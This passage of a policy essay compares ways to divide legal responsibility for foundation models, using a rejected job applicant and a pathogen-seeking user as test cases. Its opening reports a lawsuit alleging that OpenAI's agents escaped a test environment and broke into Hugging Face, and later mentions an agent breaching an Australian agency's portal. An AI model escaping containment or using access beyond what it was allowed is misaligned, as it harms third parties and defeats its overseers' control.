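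States have also begun to sue. Florida's attorney general filed a complaint against OpenAI in June 2026 under common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It accuses the company of assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while the product encouraged self-harm and violence, Fortune (2026) reported. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

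In these cases the developer also sells the product, which makes it much easier to choose a defendant. *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns what a developer does before it sells anything. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

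Bonta's first main claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. His second is that developing such models without adequate safeguards and monitoring is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

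OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and listed the reports and safeguards the company had produced since July. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because the company could have expected a problem that every major lab had identified. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's answer to subpoenas as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

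The state wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The orders Bonta seeks probably matter more, because they would require OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

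### What the contracts say about human review

Contracts can't remove an injured person's rights under the EU directive, but they influence which company finally bears the cost.

Large developers generally expect the customer to provide human review. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in employment, credit, medicine and several other fields without human review. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 has a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review the output before it becomes final, and requires the customer to disclose that it used AI. The policy covers CV screening, but applies these requirements only when output goes directly to consumers. A tool that one business sells to another's recruiters may therefore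 fall outside them.

None of these policies sets a minimum time for review or a share of errors the reviewer must catch. A recruiter with 96 seconds for each CV would probably satisfy the wording. The policies may still protect the developer, which can say that the customer broke the terms if nobody reviewed the rankings. The customer could then become a corporate version of the moral crumple zone.

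The three developers also offer business customers an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain legal claims by outsiders. It applies to claims that the model or its output infringes intellectual property, so it would not cover a discrimination claim. Customers must cover claims that arise from their own breaches of the usage rules. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan, on the buyer's side of the market, takes a similar approach and leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client.

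Suppose the software firm pays a developer €60,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, which is a common term. If applicants win €500,000 from the firm, it could recover only €60,000 from the developer, even if the model caused all the harm. The EU directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to reclaim money from small software companies that supply components, but it gives no equivalent protection to a small company that buys its component from a very large one.

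### Whom can the rejected applicant sue?

The applicant who cared for her father for two years has lost a chance at a job. She hasn't suffered an injury or lost property, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover her loss, even if the CV tool was defective. The table shows her remaining legal options if she lives in the EU.

| Defendant | Likely basis | What she has to show | Main difficulty |
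|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Discrimination law | Facts suggesting that penalising career gaps puts women at a particular disadvantage | She sees only her own result |
| Software firm | National fault law | The firm was careless, and this cost her the chance | She has no contract with the firm and may not know its name |
| Model developer | National fault law | The same, and that the fault came from the model | The firm's instructions or the retailer's settings could equally be to blame |

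Her best claim is against the retailer. Under EU equality law, if she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the retailer must prove that it didn't discriminate or that it had a good reason to penalise gaps. Relying on a supplier's ranking doesn't relieve the retailer of liability.

Those facts are hard to get. In 2012, in a case brought by Galina Meister, a rejected applicant, the EU's Court of Justice decided that applicants have no right under these laws to learn whether the employer hired someone else. But if an employer refuses to disclose anything, a court may count that against the employer. The test that would help the applicant most is to run the same CV with and without the gap, but only the software firm can easily do this.

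She might also win very little. She was one of 400 applicants and might not have got an interview even with a fair ranking. National law may cap compensation if the employer proves that the only harm was its refusal to consider her application. A lawyer could reasonably tell her that the case would cost more than it was worth, unless a union or an equality body brought it for many applicants.

In the United States, she could try Mobley's theory and sue the software firm as the retailer's agent. According to Mills, since 1 October 2026 employers in Connecticut have not been able to cite their use of an automated tool as a defence against a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider testing for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee that the employer wins.

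### Who ends up paying?

The case for relying on liability is that regulators don't have to predict every use of a model. Each company has to consider what harm its own part could cause, and the one that can prevent harm most cheaply should end up taking care. Singhal approves of rules that follow an action along the chain and give each party the responsibility it can bear, but he thinks they should also reach the people who shaped the model's judgement during training.

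Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers may stop a company from using agents if it can neither manage the risk nor insure against it. They propose a legal and technical register for agents as a remedy, so they have some interest in presenting existing law as inadequate. But the worry is reasonable for a small retailer, which can't inspect or retrain the model and for which one large claim might exceed a year's earnings.

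Whether small deployers bear the cost depends on the harm. For injuries, the new EU product liability directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, since they can spread the cost over all their customers and usually know more about the product. A small clinic that uses a defective diagnostic tool as instructed isn't strictly liable under the directive. For discrimination in hiring, small deployers largely do bear the cost. A retailer that uses a hiring tool is the easiest company for an applicant to sue, its supplier may owe the applicant nothing, and contracts further up the supply chain limit what anyone can recover.

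Liability also gives a developer less incentive to prevent harm when more companies stand between it and the people harmed. Suppose a retailer screens job applicants with a software firm's tool, and the tool is biased. If only a few applicants claim, and all of them claim against the retailer, the software firm may never pay for a bias it could have found with one test. The retailer could partly correct this by refusing to buy the tool unless the firm provides the results of that test and an indemnity for discrimination claims. A national chain might get both, but a shop with thirty employees would probably have to accept the firm's standard terms.

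## Which ways of dividing oversight have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed at least five ways to divide responsibility for overseeing foundation models. Lawmakers could regulate what people do with AI, whatever the technology; put most of the work on the model's developer; split it between companies by statute; let companies divide it by contract; or hold a model back at set stages until a regulator approves it. A country could combine several of these. A small business, such as a shop with thirty employees, depends on what lawmakers choose because it can't negotiate a better division with its supplier.

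Four questions help to compare the proposed ways of dividing oversight: whether whoever has the duty knows enough to carry it out, whether they can change anything, whether they have a reason to, and whom the arrangement leaves out.

How the proposals compare depends on the harm. One test case is the applicant the CV tool ranked near the bottom because she had spent two years caring for her father. The other is a person who asks a general assistant how to grow a dangerous pathogen and gets competent help.

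### Regulating uses and the chain of risk

Wang and colleagues think regulators should generally start from how people use AI and what results. An employment regulator would apply the same rule to a ranking from a language model, an older scoring tool or a spreadsheet, so an employer couldn't avoid the rule by switching technology.

They illustrate the alternative with EU law on genetically modified crops. The law covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. These crops escaped the rules, although they may be at least as risky. A developer could similarly stop training just below a computing threshold.

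Wang and colleagues would regulate the technology itself only as a last resort, when a rule about uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and regulating the technology would do more good than harm. Nuclear safety is one precedent, because the damage from a meltdown is too severe and lasting to deal with afterwards. Wang and colleagues also suggest that image generators might need filters against sexual images of real people, which anyone can now make instantly, cheaply and in large numbers.

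They also recommend looking beyond AI companies to the whole *risk chain*, the steps that lead from someone's intention to the harm. To make a biological weapon, a person needs an idea, then data such as a pathogen's genome, then a live organism to culture, test and release. Each step takes knowledge, materials, equipment or time. Regulators should find out which of these obstacles the existing rules depend on and whether AI removes them. A model might merge several steps into one, find a method that uses materials nobody controls, or make the work faster and cheaper.

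A model that explains biology well could make rules useless if they rely on journals removing sensitive methods from papers. It may have little effect on rules that rely on controlling access to dangerous materials, so a regulator that considers these effects might decide that the most useful company to regulate is one that sells DNA.

This approach needs a competent regulator for every important use, but people use general assistants in ways nobody has listed. It also puts much of the burden on companies that can't correct the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the law rarely holds makers of general tools liable for what customers do with them, and give the example of telephones used to plan crimes.

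The telephone comparison seems weak because a telephone maker could hardly have built a phone that blocks only criminal calls, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse some requests. Wang and colleagues would leave developers with some responsibility but don't say how much, which a software firm would need to know to plan its tests.

### Putting most duties on the model developer

Some model abilities are dangerous in any product. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

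The essay proposes legislation for *frontier* models, the most capable ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test each model. The government could block a release, or stop training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
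- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has.
- A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, based its proposal on aviation. A qualified outsider would test each model above a threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks, with protection against political favouritism.

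The practical case for assigning oversight to the developer is that it can do once what each of its customers would otherwise have to do separately. If 5,000 companies build products on a model, the developer can test whether the model helps users make dangerous pathogens and train it to refuse. Few of those companies would employ a biologist who could design such a test.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He also objects that the plan doesn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

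Suppose a full assessment costs $3 million. A developer that earns $20 billion a year and releases six models would pay $18 million, or 0.09% of its revenue. An insurer with 40 small custom models would pay $120 million, probably more than the models are worth.

Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, and the insurer's models would almost certainly fall below a threshold of computing power. This objection would be strong against a law that covered every model. A start-up training a frontier model would have to pay the $3 million, but that is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop one.

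But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A law that exempts small models to protect the insurer also exempts a small model that somebody has altered to help with weapons. Moving the threshold in either direction would weaken one of these criticisms but strengthen the other.

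Some critics support regulation but distrust the people proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei partly agrees in his second essay, arguing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A rule that benefits a company can still be right, but the company's interest is a good reason to have people with no ties to the industry choose the tests and the evaluators.

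Even a completely independent version would not help the rejected applicant, because the proposed tests cover national security risks, which do not include a CV tool misreading career gaps.

### Splitting duties by statute

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was meant to be an example of dividing oversight by statute. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law used "developer" for whoever builds the system that helps make the decision, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for whoever builds the foundation model. In the hiring example, the software firm is the developer under Colorado's law and the retailer is the deployer.

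Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. The state postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the law drew a challenge in federal court. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, called the earlier effort "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave that start date in *A view from DC*.

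The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly about information, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The software firm must tell the retailer the tool's intended uses, its known limits, the categories of training data and how to use it properly. The retailer must notify applicants before it uses the tool in a decision about them. If it turns an applicant down, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to correct wrong personal data and how to request "meaningful human review".

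The rejected applicant could benefit considerably, because she would learn that a tool had ranked her and could require a person to reconsider her application. According to the law firm Proskauer, the law protects job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone whose access to an opportunity there is at stake.

Review on request also makes better use of the recruiter's time. If the retailer turns down 360 of 400 applicants and 5% of those 360 ask for a review, she has 18 cases, which take just under five hours even at 16 minutes each.

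But an applicant will ask only if she suspects something is wrong. An explanation such as "limited recent experience" might be accurate without revealing that the tool marks down everyone with a gap in their work history. The surviving duties mostly help people who complain, whereas the ones Colorado dropped would have given a company a reason to look for the fault before anyone complained.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) seems only partly right to describe the rewrite of Colorado's 2024 law as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes. The 2024 law already depended on how someone used a system. The larger change is from preventing discrimination to disclosing how a company made its decision.

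Enforcement is fairly weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the law; applicants can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $20,000 per violation, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it is knowing or repeated. In state discrimination cases, the software firm and the retailer share liability according to fault, but the software firm is liable only if the retailer used the tool as intended. A maker that excludes hiring from its assistant's intended uses would presumably not be liable if a retailer used it for hiring, which gives makers another reason to describe intended uses narrowly.

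The state has yet to decide which tools the law covers. A tool must "materially influence" a decision, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. 葉 reports that the attorney general's office asked for views on a low and a high threshold for this influence. Either threshold would clearly cover a ranking, but a CV summary might be covered only under the low one.

At a hearing on 26 October, businesses and consumer groups asked for opposite changes to the draft rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions went beyond the statute. Crenshaw also wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties, because the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" wouldn't be binding. The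 privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before either Colorado statute. It distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service, and it gives both duties when the AI is "high-impact". High-impact uses include hiring.

| | Colorado, SB 26-189 | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
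|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Gives the retailer information about the tool | Manages risks, plans explanations and human supervision, keeps records |
| Retailer that buys the tool | Notifies and explains; offers human review | Few duties, because it normally counts as a user |
| Developer of a very large model | No separate duties | Must identify and reduce risks if training took at least 10²⁶ operations and the model meets further criteria |
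| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |

The Korean Act, unlike the EU's, defines an affected person. It states as a principle that such a person should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. But the retailer, the only company the applicant has dealt with, has few duties under the Act. Korean civil society groups objected to this before the law took effect. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is little evidence yet of how the Act works when a company resists.

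Colorado and South Korea have almost opposite gaps. Colorado gives the applicant rights against the retailer but no longer requires an assessment of the tool. South Korea requires the software firm to manage the tool's risks but requires little of the employer that chooses how to use it. A legislature could avoid both gaps by combining Colorado's rights for applicants with South Korea's duties for software firms.

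Dividing duties by statute gives an applicant rights without requiring her to sign a contract with anyone. But a statute fixes roles that companies can change quickly. Colorado spent two years revising its law before the law applied to anyone, and in that time companies began giving AI agents jobs that the original drafters had probably not considered.

### Sharing duties by control and contract

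Singapore relies on guidance, which it can revise more easily. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework's recommendations start before an agent is switched on, when an organisation should decide whether the task suits an agent at all and limit the tools and data the agent can reach.

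Next, the organization should settle who is accountable, both among its own teams and between itself and outside suppliers, including through contract terms. It should choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as before an irreversible step, and check whether these approvals work. The framework also covers technical tests, monitoring and training for the people who use the agent.

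The principle behind this division is that each party is responsible for what it controls. This is clearer in Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, which borrowed the principle from cloud computing. A cloud company, for example, secures its data centres, while the customer looks after its own passwords and settings.

The retailer whose office agent rejected five applicants while scheduling interviews would be responsible for connecting the agent to the inbox, and the agent's maker would be responsible for whether the retailer could turn off the agent's ability to send email. If the retailer ran the agent on downloaded weights, the retailer would have more control and so would take on more of the oversight. It is hard to shift responsibility in this way under a statute with fixed roles.

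The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, treats accountability as a chain in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024). Companies disclose information about a system, independent evaluators check it, and regulators, courts or customers impose consequences. The chain covers both development and use because a system that passed its tests can still fail in a setting its developer never saw.

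The NTIA's account shows that a contract alone may not ensure oversight. A software firm might promise the retailer accurate information, but the promise offers little protection if nobody checks the information or the retailer can't afford to sue. The NTIA therefore also recommended that the government require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems.

Contracts also tend to divide responsibility according to bargaining power more than control, because large developers write the standard terms. Those harmed, such as the rejected applicant or the Australian agency whose portal OpenAI's agent breached, usually haven't signed one.

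A government can reduce the first problem by publishing standard contract terms or insisting on better ones when it buys AI. Large employers could do the same. Neither measure helps people who aren't party to the contract much, so this approach probably works best on top of legal duties that companies can't contract out of. It is useful for details such as who keeps which log, which lawmakers would struggle to specify for every product.

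### Requiring approval at set stages

A drug maker in the United States needs the FDA's permission at several points. It submits laboratory results before testing a drug on people, runs trials of increasing size, and must get approval before selling the drug. The FDA can still demand safety data afterwards.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a similar system for foundation models in *Safe before sale* (2023). Regulators would set approval gates at important points in a model's life, and the developer would have to prove that the model was safe enough to pass. Regulators and independent evaluators would have access to the model, and fees from industry would help pay for their work. Checks would continue after release.

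Like the Ada Lovelace Institute's system, Amodei's proposals let a government stop a model, but the two differ when the evidence is unclear. As Amodei words it, the government can *block* a model if it finds an unacceptable risk, so an inconclusive test would presumably lead to a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's system puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the same test would delay the release.

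A gate is attractive because it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but under a gate someone else decides, and the developer can't sell the model until they have.

The most common worry is delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in both the United States and Europe. A general-purpose model would be obsolete long before then.

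However, reviewing a model wouldn't have to take nearly so long. Suppose a review takes three months and a developer finishes a new model every two months. Customers would still get a new model every two months, each three months late, as long as the regulator could examine two at once. The delay is a real drawback, especially if the new version corrects a dangerous fault in the old one. But a developer that needed to withdraw a bad update could go back to a version the regulator had already approved.

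A harder problem is deciding what to approve. A drug trial tests whether a drug treats a particular disease, but a foundation model has no single intended use to test. Almost every use of a general assistant is like a doctor prescribing an approved drug for a different condition. A regulator could therefore test for a few severe dangers before release and leave uses such as hiring or medicine to later checks on the product. That seems workable, but employers would not learn from the pre-release tests whether the model is good at reading CVs.

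### The same four questions

The table shows how each approach does on the four questions if its rules work roughly as intended.

| Approach | Does the duty-holder have the information? | Can it act? | Does it have an incentive? | Who is left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses and the risk chain | Yes about the setting, often not about the model | It can stop the use, but seldom change the model | Yes, where a regulator or a victim can act | People harmed by uses that no regulator covers |
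| Duties on the model developer | Yes about abilities, little about uses | Yes, until it publishes the weights | Mainly if outsiders can block a release | People harmed by ordinary errors or by models below the threshold |
| Split by statute | In part, if companies pass it on | Each can act on its own part | As strong as the enforcement | Depends on the drafting, as Colorado and South Korea show |
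| Control and contract | Good between large companies | Yes, if the contract follows actual control | Commercial, so weak towards outsiders | Small customers and people with no contract |
| Approval at stages | As good as the tests | Yes, before release | Strong, because there is no sale without approval | People harmed by faults that appear only in use |

Under all five approaches, no single company both knows how people use a model and can change the model. The approaches differ in which company has to cope with that separation.

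Lawmakers can change incentives more easily than they can change who has the relevant knowledge, for example by raising a fine or letting a regulator block a sale. But a strong incentive can reward the wrong thing. If a developer must pass a test before selling a model, and the test measures danger poorly, the developer may work on raising its score instead of making the model safer.

### Applying them to the rejected applicant

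In the applicant's case, the oversight duties need to fall on a party close to the use, because the software firm is usually best placed to find and correct a fault like the one that affected her.

Approval of the underlying model would be almost useless to her, because the model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still rank carers too low in this tool. Putting the duties on the developer would have the same drawback.

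Regulating uses does much better, because discrimination law applies to the retailer whatever software it bought. A statutory split can also give people a way to find out that a tool ranked them and require the firm to test the tool, both of which discrimination law often lacks. Colorado's new law provides only the disclosure. A contract could require the testing, but only if the retailer thinks to ask and is large enough to insist.

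The best arrangement for her would therefore combine Colorado's notice, explanation and human review with a rule requiring the software firm to run the same CVs with and without a career gap before selling the tool. The retailer would need to report overruled rankings to the firm. The model's developer would mostly have to supply honest documentation.

The drawbacks are that a small firm might have to test for dozens of characteristics and that some applicants would ask for reviews that change nothing. But a wrong ranking can often be reversed if someone finds it before the retailer fills the job, so it makes sense to rely partly on correcting mistakes afterwards.

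### Applying them to dangerous technical help

Someone who wants to grow a pathogen may be using an ordinary AI assistant at home, where no employer has chosen the task and nobody has assigned a trained overseer. Only the user knows what the help is for, and they have a strong reason to hide it.

A duty on the user is nearly useless as oversight, because making biological weapons is already a serious crime and terms of service won't deter someone prepared to commit it. Colorado's law wouldn't apply, because the assistant isn't influencing a decision about a consumer. A contract could require the company behind the assistant to monitor requests, but it couldn't make the model less capable.

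The developer, by contrast, can test for this ability without knowing the setting. It can then filter requests, close accounts and train the model to refuse.

Outside approval is also much more valuable here than for the CV tool. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the model if the tests turn out to have been inadequate, and the harm might be irreversible. Making the developer wait three months therefore seems reasonable, but much less so for the CV tool, where a recruiter could correct a mistake the same afternoon.

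Developer duties and a gate aren't enough, because a developer in another country may ignore both. Wang and colleagues' risk chain is useful here because someone seeking to misuse a model still needs materials and a laboratory. If a model's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous attempts, and screening by companies that sell DNA stopped 90% of the rest, 0.5% of attempts would get past both.

*Attempts that get past both = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%*

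If someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model, the share that gets through rises sharply to 10%, though this is still much lower than it would be with no screening. The calculation also assumes that the two defences fail independently. A model that suggested a route using materials nobody screens would defeat both at once, and suppliers would never see a suspicious order.

The scale of the harm explains only part of the difference between the two cases. Sexual images made without the subject's consent usually harm one person at a time, as a bad ranking does, but Wang and colleagues still think such images may justify a rule about the technology. Anyone can make one at home, where no employer or other organisation can check it before it does harm. The retailer using the CV tool can stop a bad ranking before it harms the applicant, if the law gives the retailer a reason to check.
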